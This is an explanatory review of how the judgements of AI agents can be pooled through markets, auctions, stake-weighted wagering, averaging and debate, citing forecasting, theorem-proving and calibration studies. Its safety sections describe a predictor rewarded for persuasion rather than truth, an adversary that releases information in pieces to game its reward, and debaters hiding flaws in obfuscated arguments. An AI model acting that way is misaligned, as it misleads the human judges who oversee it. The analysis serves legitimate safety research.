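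Theory predicts such a lopsided result. If agents bet in proportion to their beliefs, the wealth of the agent with the exact reading typically grows by a factor of about 1.38 per round relative to that of the agent with the 10% sensor, which compounds to about 440,000 after 40 rounds. But by then the price is one agent's opinion, and if another agent knows more about the subject of the next questions, it has almost nothing left to bet. In a separate market, two agents with identical information finished with different amounts of money, so wealth depended on something besides knowledge. Betting also can't shift money toward agents with better records if all the agents fail on the same hard questions, as Begin and colleagues found theirs tended to do.

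Qi and colleagues use money to decide which agent acts, not how much weight its forecast gets. Each agent is a language model with a prompt, a wake-up condition and a fixed bid. When the task's state meets several agents' conditions, the highest bidder among them acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward from the task.

If a planner bids 2, an executor bids 5, a verifier bids 6, and a correct final answer earns 10, the planner pays 2 to the house and receives 5 from the executor, for a profit of 3. The executor makes 1 and the verifier makes 4. If the answer is wrong, the verifier loses 6 while the other two keep their profits. The error affects their earnings only later, once the verifier has gone bankrupt and nobody pays for the executor's work. The auction resembles the one that Oesterheld and colleagues designed for hypotheses, except that agents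 here promise nothing about the reward when they bid. Between tasks, agents pay rent. The system copies rich agents with small changes to their prompts and replaces bankrupt ones.

On a set of mathematics problems, a population of agents limited to short outputs improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run. The mean across runs was 43.9%, below the 51.9% that the same underlying model scores alone and without that limit. On financial research questions, the market scored 60.0%, compared with 50.0% for a debate among similarly limited agents and 45.0% for a single agent. However, the market had first trained on 30 tasks, selecting and rewriting prompts as it went, and the debating agents had no such process. The result therefore supports the combination of market and training, but doesn't show that the auction beats debate when both receive the same computation.

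Someone still has to set the rent and the rewards in this system, even though no one sets weights. When Qi and colleagues changed the rent and rewards, mean accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to between 39.0% and 41.8%. Little theory exists to guide such choices. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025), which proposes that agents bid for the right to read parts of a shared message, identifies precise theoretical results as the field's most pressing need.

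Cost may be a better argument for these systems than accuracy. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), a market of agents running a small Gemini model achieved 82% of the accuracy gain from replacing a single small agent with a much larger Gemini model. The market's agents cost 19.7 times less to run than the larger model, or 10.4 times less after counting the program that assesses their work. These figures don't show how accurate the small model would be for the same money if it answered several times and a vote picked the final answer.

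Mathematical proof is a good place to try decentralised control because a proof checker can settle every claim without dispute. *Agent Hunt* (Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban, 2026) sets up a simulated bounty market to translate algebraic topology into a form that a computer can check. Agents propose lemmas (smaller statements useful for a larger proof), attach bounties to them, and compete to prove them. *Market Incentivization for Theorem Proving with LLM Agents* (Constantine, Pan and Ganesh), presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a market in which profits and losses determine how a population of theorem-proving agents evolves. Its abstract calls the results preliminary and gives neither a success rate nor a baseline, so it is not yet evidence that agents prove more theorems with a market than without one.

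### Whether agents know when to bid

An agent that can predict which tasks it will solve is valuable even if it often fails. Suppose a task is worth $10. A cheap agent costs $1 to run and solves half of such tasks, and an expensive one costs $3 and solves 80%, with each agent's success independent of the other's. Always using the cheap agent yields an average of $4 per task after costs. Always using the expensive one yields $5, and so does running both. If each agent could predict perfectly whether it would succeed, and bid only when it would, the cheap agent would take the half it can solve, the expensive one would take 80% of the rest, and the average yield would be $7.30.

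Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, prove that a market with such agents never does worse than any of the three fixed rules. They then test whether real models have the self-knowledge this requires. Six models read 93 real software problems and estimated their chance of fixing each one in a single attempt and the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) the attempt would use.

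| Model | Mean stated chance | Actual pass rate | Simulated auctions won | Tokens forecast | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
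| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

In the simulated auctions, a model won a task if its bid was below a price drawn at random between $0 and $1. It then received that price if its fix worked and paid a $2 penalty if it didn't. Fradkin and Krishnan calculated each bid as the payment at which a model with stated chance p would expect to break even:

b = (token cost + 2(1 − p)) / p

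Excluding token costs, a model with a stated confidence of 93% bids 15 cents, while one with a stated confidence of 63% bids $1.17, too high to win at any price on offer. Gemini and GPT-5.2 fixed the same share of the problems, but Gemini won nearly 16 times as many auctions because its stated confidence was higher.

Telling the models about their own records helped only partly. Fradkin and Krishnan added a summary of each model's past pass rate and overconfidence to the prompt, and the average estimated chance of passing rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual pass rate of 79.0%. The average Brier score improved from 0.184 to 0.169, but giving the overall pass rate for every problem would have scored about 0.166. The models' estimates were now roughly right on average but still didn't identify which problems they would fail, which is the information a market needs. Later models may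 do better.

Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a live version on 50 of the problems. The six models bid for each problem, and if the winner failed, a different model got a second attempt. The market fixed 29 problems, against 24 for GPT-5.2 alone with two attempts, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.3). The market also used a third more tokens, 5.82 million against 4.37 million, and could draw on six models instead of one.

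A fairer comparison kept the same six models and the same limits but let one model assign the tasks. This central router fixed 27 problems, and a rerun of the market fixed 23. The same market had fixed 29 the first time, so a gap of four problems is weak evidence about which method is better. With the summaries of past performance added, the market fixed 28. Another useful baseline would pick a model at random and give the retry to a different one, to separate the value of the bids from the value of a second opinion. Code fixes can't be averaged, so this baseline is about as close as the task comes to a plain vote.

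### A market in arguments

*AI safety via market making*, a 2020 proposal by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, uses the logic of a market to train a model to report what a person would believe after hearing every relevant argument. For a yes-or-no question, training works as follows.

1. A predictor states the probability that a human judge will finally answer yes.
2. A second model, the adversary, writes the statement that it expects to move the prediction furthest.
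3. The predictor reads the statement and predicts again. The two models repeat these steps until the prediction stops moving.
4. The human considers the question and all the statements and gives a final probability.
5. Training rewards the predictor for how close each of its predictions came to that final probability, and the adversary for how far each statement moved the next prediction.

Suppose the predictor starts with a probability of 0.80 that a bridge design is safe. The adversary points out an error in the load calculation, and the prediction falls to 0.30. The adversary then gains by showing that the error concerns a part the builders won't use, which brings the prediction back to 0.75. After enough training, the predictor should anticipate both points and start near 0.75, leaving the adversary little to gain. The engineers then keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

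The predictor resembles a market maker, and the adversary resembles a trader who can change the probability of the event. If the price is 0.50 and a trader knows an argument that will raise the probability to 0.90, the trader can buy 20 contracts for $10 and make the argument, after which the contracts will be worth $18. If nobody can profit by moving the price this way, it already accounts for the arguments that nobody has made. But the scheme has no budgets or accumulated wealth, so the case for shifting money to agents with good records doesn't apply.

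Hubinger claims two advantages over debate. First, the adversary can raise any argument that might change the judge's mind, whereas a debate between two AI systems shows the judge the best arguments for two positions. Second, Hubinger thinks it is easier to check that a model doesn't plan at all than to check where its planning stops. Debaters have to plan within a debate but not across debates, whereas both of Hubinger's models should care only about the current step, since an adversary that planned ahead could release its information in small pieces to collect more reward.

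### What the scheme can verify

Readers of the proposal disputed how hard a question it could handle. One commenter gave the example of adding 1,024 numbers for a judge who can add only two at a time. In a debate, one side can claim a total for each half of the list. The opponent challenges the half that is wrong, and after ten halvings the judge has a single number to check. In market making, the judge has no reason to believe a claim about half the list, so the adversary would have to lead the judge through all 1,023 additions.

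Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own answers, for example, that the first half of the list sums to 400 and the second to 600, so the total is 1,000. The judge can check lists of one number directly. Once the predictor is right about those, it can't be stably wrong about lists of two, and so on up to the full list. The commenter objected that this requires every question to break down into simpler ones. Otherwise, the predictor could justify "2 + 5 = 8" by citing its answer that 8 − 5 = 2, and justify that answer by citing the first. Outside arithmetic, it often isn't clear which of two questions is simpler.

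Hubinger stated the claim in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. According to the updated list in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, plain debate can solve problems that need only a moderate amount of memory (PSPACE), and market making can solve those that need only exponential time (EXP). If messages can point to other texts of any length, market making can solve every problem that a program can decide.

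These results assume perfectly trained models and a human who follows a prescribed strategy without error. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, where Hubinger sets out most of the proofs, states that the proofs don't show that a human could verify the answers, only that a perfect model's answers would be correct. A commenter there argued that no physical machine could be perfect in this sense, so we can learn little from the proofs about the safety of models that engineers can train. The theorems seem most useful for showing that the scheme has no built-in limit, and they are weak grounds for trusting a particular prediction.

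The prediction also might never stop moving. For every answer, including the true one, there may be a statement that would make the judge doubt it, and the adversary earns its reward by finding it. Even a stable prediction could be worthless. One reader imagined an opening statement so manipulative that the human refuses to read further, after which the prediction never changes.

The most serious worry, which Hubinger concedes, is that the scheme trains the predictor on what the human finally believes, whether or not it is true. A false argument may remain more convincing than any true one even after the human has heard every reply. Hubinger hopes the adversary could expose lies by questioning earlier versions of itself and inspecting their internal workings. That might catch a statement that contradicts information inside the model, but it wouldn't help when that information contains the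 same mistake as the human's beliefs.

### Two copies of one model

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) built a simplified version by prompting two copies of the same model. One copy makes a claim, explains it and gives it a probability. The other argues for whatever would shift that probability most. The exchange stops after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three probabilities are within 0.2 of one another, so 0.42, 0.50 and 0.58 count as agreement even though 0.42 and 0.58 fall on opposite sides of even odds.

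Gho and colleagues tested 16 models on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. The reported gain of up to 10% is the average for the Qwen models on questions about justice, where accuracy rose by 9.99 percentage points. On the same questions, accuracy fell by an average of 1.00 point for the GPT models and 0.86 points for the Llama models. Across all five sets, the procedure clearly helped most of the Qwen models, whose accuracy fell in only 2 of 35 combinations of model and question set. The benefit was much less consistent for the other nine models, whose accuracy fell in 20 of 45 combinations.

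The baseline was the model's first judgement, which takes one call. The full procedure takes five to 19 calls, so some of the gain may come from giving the model more chances to think. Gho and colleagues also compared their method with debate and reported accuracy up to 8% higher, although in some configurations debate improved more over its own starting point. They didn't compare their method with a majority vote among ten separate answers from the same model, which would take about half as many calls as the longest runs.

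## The case for averaging answers or arguing instead

A market of AI agents needs budgets, a pricing formula and several rounds of trading. Averaging the agents' answers needs none of these, so a market is worth building only if its price is more accurate than a good average. It should also be more accurate than the answer the agents reach by arguing.

### Markets against polls of forecasters

The first large experiment on this question used human forecasters in a geopolitical tournament. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 participants to markets or "prediction polls" and collected forecasts on 261 events over two seasons. Market participants traded through an order book and competed on earnings. Poll participants stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and competed on Brier scores.

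In both seasons, the market price was more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But the team polls outperformed the market when Atanasov and colleagues gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the combined forecast.

The first two corrections give a poll features that a market already has. A poll forecast stays in the average until its author changes it, so someone who said 30% in March and then forgot about it still pulls down the average in June. A market price follows the latest trades, and traders with good records already have more money behind their views. So part of the market's lead over the simple mean probably had little to do with betting itself, and a formula could remove it.

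However, some of the winning polls' gain may have come from discussion rather than pooling. Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets* describes teams of up to 15 people who collaborated on their forecasts.

The polls' advantage was largest early in questions that stayed open for a long time. One possible reason is that a trader gains little by tying up money in a contract that won't pay for months. AI agents with invented budgets don't have to wait that long, but a market that closes after three rounds has little time to correct bad early prices.

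In a later experiment, reported in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019), the same people traded on geopolitical events and stated their beliefs about them. Prices combined with stated beliefs were significantly more accurate than prices alone. The traders knew things that their trades had not put into the price, as one would expect if some of them ran short of money or held back out of caution. Anyone who runs a market of AI agents can use this result with little extra effort by asking each agent for its probability when it bets.

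### Why an average is too cautious

Recalibration corrects an average's underconfidence, which occurs even when every forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, and two forecasters each receive an independent hint that is right 70% of the time. Each says 0.70 if the hint points to "yes" and 0.30 if it points to "no". When both say 0.70, the average is also 0.70, but the event happens 84.5% of the time, because each hint multiplies the odds by 7/3 and the combined odds are 49 to 9.

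The same thing happens with any group of calibrated forecasters who disagree some of the time. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be their forecasts, M the mean of those forecasts, and Y the outcome, 1 or 0. Calibration implies that the covariance of each forecast with the outcome equals the variance of the forecast. The covariance of the mean with the outcome is therefore the average of the individual variances. Averaging cancels some of the forecasters' movements, so the variance of the mean is smaller than that. Hence

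Cov(M, Y) / Var(M) = (average of the Var(Xᵢ)) / Var(M) > 1

The left-hand side is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the outcome from the mean forecast. A calibrated forecast has a slope of 1. A slope above 1 means the frequency of the event varies more than the average forecast does. In the example, the slope is 0.04/0.0232, or about 1.72.

A common correction raises the odds to a power a greater than 1, which turns a probability p into

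pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

This leaves a forecast of 0.50 unchanged and moves all others towards 0 or 1. With a = 2, a forecast of 0.70 becomes 0.845, which is the right answer for the two forecasters with separate hints.

The right value of a depends on how much information the forecasters share. If both had received the same hint, 0.70 would have been correct and 0.845 too confident. When the two agree, mistakenly correcting for a shared hint worsens the Brier score by about 0.021, as much as failing to correct for separate hints. An engineer therefore has to estimate a from questions that have already settled. AI models trained on much the same text probably share a lot of information, so a gentler correction is probably better for them.

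A market can have the same fault. The price among Kelly bettors is a wealth-weighted mean of their beliefs, so two bettors who both believe 0.70 and learn nothing from each other produce a price of 0.70. Comparing a recalibrated average with a recalibrated price would be fairer than comparing it with a raw one.

### Pooling AI forecasts

The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots and professional human forecasters answer the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). The bot team had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

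Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places. So a pool of bots can match a pool of professionals even though no single bot matches the best professionals.

The choice of bots clearly made a difference of more than ten points. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals, and teams of 30 or more did worse than the team of ten. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), a study of human forecasting, treats the choice of forecasters and the choice of system as separate decisions. An engineer who uses an average has to choose the forecasters before seeing their answers, whereas a market is supposed to make that choice gradually.

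Bots' scores differed much less when they ran the same model in different ways. In the spring tournament, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, eleven bots used DeepSeek-R1 with different search tools. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes their scores as so close that any differences could be noise.

In *Wisdom of the Machines* (2026), Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues compared combining answers from different models with combining repeated answers from one model. They showed three models photographs and asked them to estimate the weights of people and small objects and the prices of products. With the randomness setting at zero, the median of one answer from each model was closer to the truth than 68% of individual guesses, compared with a figure of 65% that they cite for human crowds. Neither weighting the answers by the models' internal confidence nor sampling the same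 models repeatedly at higher randomness settings, which took more computation, brought a significant benefit.

The median of three answers is always one model's own answer, so the gain comes from discarding the highest and lowest guesses. This helps when the models err in different directions. On body weight, for example, two models tended to guess too low and the third too high. Fairly small models made these estimates from images, so the result is only indirect evidence about forecasts. But it suggests that an engineer with money for ten calls should spend some of it on different models, whether the agents then vote or trade.

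None of these studies ran a market among the same agents. The nearest evidence in favour of prices comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that shows forecasters the current market price on some of its questions. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. This is a strong argument for using an existing market's price, but it doesn't show that a new market of AI agents would produce an equally good price.

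### Stakes without trading

It is possible to keep the stakes and drop the trading. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang propose a scheme in which each agent reports once, giving a probability and a stake. The combined forecast is the average of the probabilities, weighted by the stakes. When the outcome is known, agent i receives

πᵢ = wᵢ · (sᵢ − b₋ᵢ − c·wᵢ)

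where wᵢ is the agent's stake, sᵢ is its score, and b₋ᵢ is a benchmark that depends only on the other agents. In the simpler version, the benchmark is the others' average score, weighted by their stakes. The last term is a charge that grows with the square of the stake, and the operator chooses the constant c.

The agent can't affect the benchmark, so whatever it stakes, it does best by stating the probability it believes. If it expects to beat the benchmark by A and stakes w, its expected payout is wA − cw², which is largest at w = A/(2c). An agent that doesn't expect to beat the benchmark stakes nothing and has no weight in the forecast. In an older scheme without the charge cw², the best stake is either zero or the maximum, so it doesn't show how large an advantage the agent expects.

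Suppose c = 1/2 and the score is 1 minus the Brier score. An agent believes 0.90 and expects the others to say 0.60. By its own estimate, it will score 0.91 on average and they will score 0.82, so it stakes 0.09. It gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 0.045 if it doesn't, so its expected gain is 0.004.

The others may reason in the same way. An agent that believes the probability is 0.60 and knows that another reported 0.90 also expects to win by 0.09, unless it suspects that the other agent is better informed. Stakes chosen this way would measure disagreement rather than knowledge. To address this, Luo and colleagues have each agent learn what to stake from its past payouts. A small neural network sets the stake from the model's internal state, and training adjusts this network without changing the model's forecasts. After each question, an agent can work out from its own payout how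 far it beat the benchmark, without seeing the other agents' answers.

Under this scheme, as in a market, agents have a reason to be honest, those with nothing to add stay out, and no central program needs access to their private information. But it has no price to trade against, so agents can't react to one another, and it doesn't need accumulated wealth. The operator may also have to pay a subsidy, as under the LMSR. With the values used here, the subsidy is at most 0.5 per question, however many agents take part.

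The simpler version also has a loophole. If two agents with equal stakes say 0.90 and 0.60, a third can say 0.75 and beat their average score by 0.0225 whatever happens, which guarantees a profit on any stake below 0.045. The third agent can do this without knowing anything about the subject, as long as it sees the other two reports. Scoring the others' pooled forecast instead of averaging their scores closes the loophole, but then an agent can sometimes gain when another agent's forecast improves.

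Luo and colleagues compared the scheme with a plain average and with weights that a central program learned from all the models' internal states. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four different modest-sized models. In the PubMedQA tests, only one model received the relevant research abstract.

| Questions | Plain average | Stakes | Central weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
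| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 76.5 | 81.2 | 82.7 | 79.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.2 | 86.8 | 87.1 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 87.4 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| PubMedQA, one relevant abstract | 76.5 | 82.1 | 84.8 | – |
| PubMedQA, with an irrelevant abstract given to a second model | 74.6 | 81.2 | 84.4 | – |

Stakes beat the plain average every time and came within three or four points of the central weights. But on two of the three tests without private information, using the best model alone would have been at least as good. Recalibrating each model's forecasts beforehand raised the PubMedQA results to 86.2% and 87.2%, above the central weights, which apparently did not use recalibrated forecasts.

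The scheme fell further behind on BayesX, an artificial forecasting test in which only one copy of a model sees the evidence. With four copies, the combined forecast differed from the correct probabilities by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for central weights. With twelve copies, the differences were 24.0 and 7.9 points. The informed copy always placed the largest stake, so the eleven uninformed copies' small stakes probably added up to enough to distort the forecast.

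BayesX also shows a risk of weighting forecasts by confidence. Its evidence often makes the correct forecast less certain, so the informed copy's forecast appears less confident than the others. With four copies, weighting by confidence gave an error of 44.0 points, compared with 33.0 for a plain average. A market in which agents bet in proportion to their confidence could have the same problem.

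### Debate before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the best-known proposal for debate, describes a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two AI agents play a zero-sum game in which each states an answer and they take turns making short statements to persuade a human judge. The judge then decides which agent said the most useful true things.

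The proposal rests on the claim that lying to a judge is harder than refuting the lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

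The judge sees a single line through the tree of possible arguments, not every point for and against each place. If both agents play well, that line is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go players is stronger by watching them play one game, without understanding the moves. The engineers need the debates only for training, and afterwards the agent can answer without one.

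In the first, very simple experiment, a weak classifier that saw six pixels of each handwritten digit identified 59.4% of the digits. When two competing agents chose the pixels, it identified 88.9%. Irving and colleagues note that this depends on the agents being unable to fake what they reveal. Debate also can't usefully settle a question if the deciding evidence is never revealed.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out four things that would have to be true for debate to make a powerful system trustworthy. Training must make the agent good at debate, good debating must mean mostly honest answers, the honesty must last after training ends, and the agent's work must be able to tolerate occasional errors.

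The second step is known to be vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable amount of time. Under the original rules, the honest debater loses because it can't say where the flaw is. In a newer design, one agent breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other assigns a probability to each, with rewards meant to remove any gain from obfuscation. This design works only if small changes in those probabilities don't change the answer. Otherwise it gives no answer, which is safe but not very useful if it happens often.

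Buhl and colleagues report that debate has generally improved the decisions of human and AI judges in experiments. The exceptions include debates with fewer rounds and debates where the debaters know little more than the judge. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from these results. For combining agents, the debaters' lack of extra knowledge matters more than the number of rounds, because copies of one model reading the same documents have little private knowledge to share.

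### What an argument carries that a price can't

A trader who sees a price fall doesn't learn why. If Alice had sold Bali contracts instead of mentioning the passport, Bob would have seen a lower price but wouldn't have known that the expedited service was relevant.

Agents that argue can also combine facts that are of little use separately. Suppose one agent knows that a patient takes a certain drug, and another knows that the drug makes a planned operation dangerous. Neither fact alone changes the odds much, so neither agent has much reason to bet, and the price of a contract on complications hardly moves. If each tells the other what it knows, both conclude that the operation is dangerous for this patient. A market could combine the facts too if its operator had also listed a contract on whether the patient takes the drug. The first agent would push that contract's price up, and the second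 could then bet on complications. But the operator would have to know in advance which facts mattered.

An agent can check an argument without knowing who made it. Markets and weighted averages need a record of settled questions to separate good forecasters from bad ones, so the case for debate is strongest on unfamiliar questions where nobody has a record. But this assumes that the listener can recognize a good argument. A debater with a persuasive false argument may lose nothing, while a trader who is wrong loses money when the contract settles, however convincing the trader's reasons seemed.

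### Agents that revise after reading one another

In many systems described as debate, there is no judge or winner. Several agents answer, read one another's reasoning, and may revise their answers before a final vote. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, compared this procedure with a plain vote on 1,189 questions from Kalshi. For each question, three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, received the same retrieved documents and had to decide whether an event had already happened, not forecast it.

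| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Independent majority vote | 82.9% |
| Independent vote weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after reading the other models' answers | 76.1% |

The vote gained little over the best model because the three tended to make the same errors. It could also override a model that was right. On the 80 election questions, the best single model got 95.0% and either kind of independent vote got 91.3%.

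Kota blames the poor result for discussion on confidently wrong models that talked others out of correct answers. The counts of changed answers don't support this explanation. The models changed only 88 of their 3,567 answers after reading the others, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That net loss of two answers can't account for a drop of nearly seven points, or about 80 questions.

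These counts imply that each model was right only about 75% or 76% of the time in the first round, before it had read anything from the others. The same models scored between 81% and 82% in the independent test. Kota describes the first round as identical to that test but lists separate prompts for the two systems, which may explain the gap. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that discussion does harm, and better evidence that it did almost nothing while requiring a second round of calls to every model.

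Earlier results are mixed. Kota cites work by Du and colleagues in which three agents debating for two rounds raised accuracy on arithmetic from about 70% to 95%. Kota also cites studies in which agents gave in to a mistaken majority or groups became less accurate as the debate went on. A plausible explanation is that an agent can check a step of arithmetic once another agent points to it, whereas an ambiguous news report can support a convincing case for either answer. If agents are as likely to abandon right answers as wrong ones, we can't expect more discussion to raise their average accuracy.

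Agreement between models is also a better sign that they are right when they have answered independently. When Kota's three models agreed without consulting one another, they were right 88.3% of the time, compared with 57.8% when they split two to one. On the 47% of questions where they agreed and their average confidence was also high, they were right 97.9% of the time. But on the 58 questions where they came to agree only in the second round, after discussion, they were right just 56.9% of the time. An engineer who wants the agents to argue should therefore record their separate answers first.

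## Are market prices calibrated?

Whether AI agents bet, vote or argue to reach a forecast, anyone who uses it needs to know if 0.70 means a 70% chance. Researchers can check this on human exchanges by counting how often contracts at each price paid out. On Kalshi and Polymarket, events with higher prices happen more often, and many sports prices are close to the actual frequencies. But the same price can correspond to quite different probabilities, depending on the subject and the time left on the contract.

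### One price, several probabilities

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on the two exchanges, up to the end of 2025. Le sorted the Kalshi trades by subject, time to closing and trade size, and fitted a curve to each group:

p* / (1 − p*) = c · (p / (1 − p))ˢ

Here p is the price and p* is the probability that best matches the outcomes. The curve is the correction for over-cautious averages, with an extra constant c to correct prices that are too high or too low throughout. If c is close to 1, a slope s above 1 means prices are too close to 0.50, and a slope below 1 means they are too far from it. The table gives some of the slopes for Kalshi.

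| Subject | Last hour | 3–6 hours before closing | 1–2 days | 2 days–1 week | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

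With c = 1, a 70-cent political contract a few days before closing corresponds to a probability of about 83%, while a 70-cent weather contract in its last hour corresponds to about 64%. Le also checked the result without assuming this type of curve and found that, at a price of 75 cents, political events happened about 89% of the time and weather events about 69%.

These figures are less precise than they look, because thousands of trades on one election all depend on the same result and are closer to one observation than to thousands. When Le allowed for this, the standard errors grew about fifty-fold, and roughly half of the variation between groups turned out to be noise. Even after this correction, political prices were too close to 50%. The same pattern appears on Polymarket, where the average political slope was 1.45.

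On Kalshi, the largest political trades were made at the least well calibrated prices. The slope was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts, compared with 1.19 for trades of a single contract. This was unexpected, because economists usually assume that large trades carry more information. On Polymarket the difference was smaller, and chance could explain it.

### Who pays for the bias

When prices are too close to 0.50, unlikely outcomes cost too much and likely ones cost too little. Economists call this the favourite-longshot bias and have known about it from horse racing since the 1940s.

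In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) measured traders' returns on Kalshi at different prices. They used the last price of 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025, along with daily prices from up to ten days earlier, and counted both sides of each trade. Buyers who paid 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit.

The average return per contract was about −20% before fees, even though traders only pass money to one another, because the average gives every contract equal weight regardless of its price. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its buyers lose an average of 40% of their stake. The people on the other side pay 95 cents, win 97% of the time and gain about 2%. The loss and the gain are both 2 cents per contract, but the average of the two percentages is −19%.

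Every Kalshi trade has a maker, who posts an offer, and a taker, who accepts it. Takers lost 31.46% on average and makers lost 9.64%. Makers who paid 50 cents or more earned 2.6%. Buyers of very cheap contracts are more often takers, and only takers paid Kalshi's fee in this period. The fee was 0.07 × P × (1 − P) for a contract priced at P dollars, which adds nearly 7% to the cost of a 5-cent contract but less than 0.4% to the cost of a 95-cent one.

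On Polymarket, the size of the bias depends on how it is measured. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) calculates, from 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts, what each purchase would have returned if the buyer had held it until the market resolved.

| What gets equal weight | Return below 10 cents | Return at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
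| Each contract | −6.30% | +0.28% |
| Each dollar | −19.35% | +0.83% |
| Each event | +4.09% | +0.39% |

One event may include dozens of contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. Longshots had worse returns in events with many contracts and in events that attracted the most longshot money, so they show no average loss when each event has equal weight. The dollar-weighted loss is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval for the return from −47% to +8%. Longshots lost money in politics and crypto but made money in sports, whether contracts or dollars are weighted equally.

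Percentage returns overstate the problem for someone who only wants a probability. The average longshot cost 1.17 cents, so a loss of 19% corresponds to an error of about a quarter of a percentage point. The larger errors were in the middle of the range. With each contract weighted equally, outcomes priced at 35 to 40 cents happened 5.9 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and those priced at 60 to 65 cents happened 7.3 points more often.

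Weighting may also explain why two studies of Kalshi disagree about politics, though the studies cover different periods too. Le found the largest errors in political markets, whereas Bürgi and colleagues found only a weak link there between price and error, which could be due to chance. Bürgi and colleagues counted each contract's daily price once. Le gave more weight to contracts with more trading, and found that political slopes fell by 0.33 on average when each trade counted equally. The case for correcting political prices is therefore strongest for heavily traded questions, such as major elections, and weaker for the obscure questions that an engineer would probably put to AI agents.

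### Why the bias exists, and whether AI traders would share it

One explanation is that people overestimate small probabilities. Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which traders disagree, pay fees and choose whether to post offers or accept them. The model matched the Kalshi returns when traders' average belief was 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%, so that on average they gave a 5% event about a 9% chance. Without this error, the model predicted that traders who post offers would profit most on cheap contracts, but they actually lost money on them. However, the researchers inferred these beliefs from returns, without asking the traders.

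Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe doubt that misjudgement is the whole explanation. It should be worst at the extremes, where they found the smallest errors, and should also affect sports. AI agents might have learned the same misjudgement from human writing. An engineer can check for this by asking each agent for its probability before it bets, which no one can do with millions of anonymous accounts.

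Another explanation is that some people enjoy long odds and accept the losses. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe identified the 10% of accounts with the strongest past tendency to buy longshots. These accounts made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases, but they lost 22.0%, close to the 20.3% that everyone else lost. So the losses don't fall mainly on a distinct group of gamblers. An AI agent presumably gets no thrill from a bet, but a market's rules can still give it a reason to buy longshots. If the operator keeps only the richest agent after each round, an agent that has fallen behind does better to buy a longshot than to take a small, safe profit.

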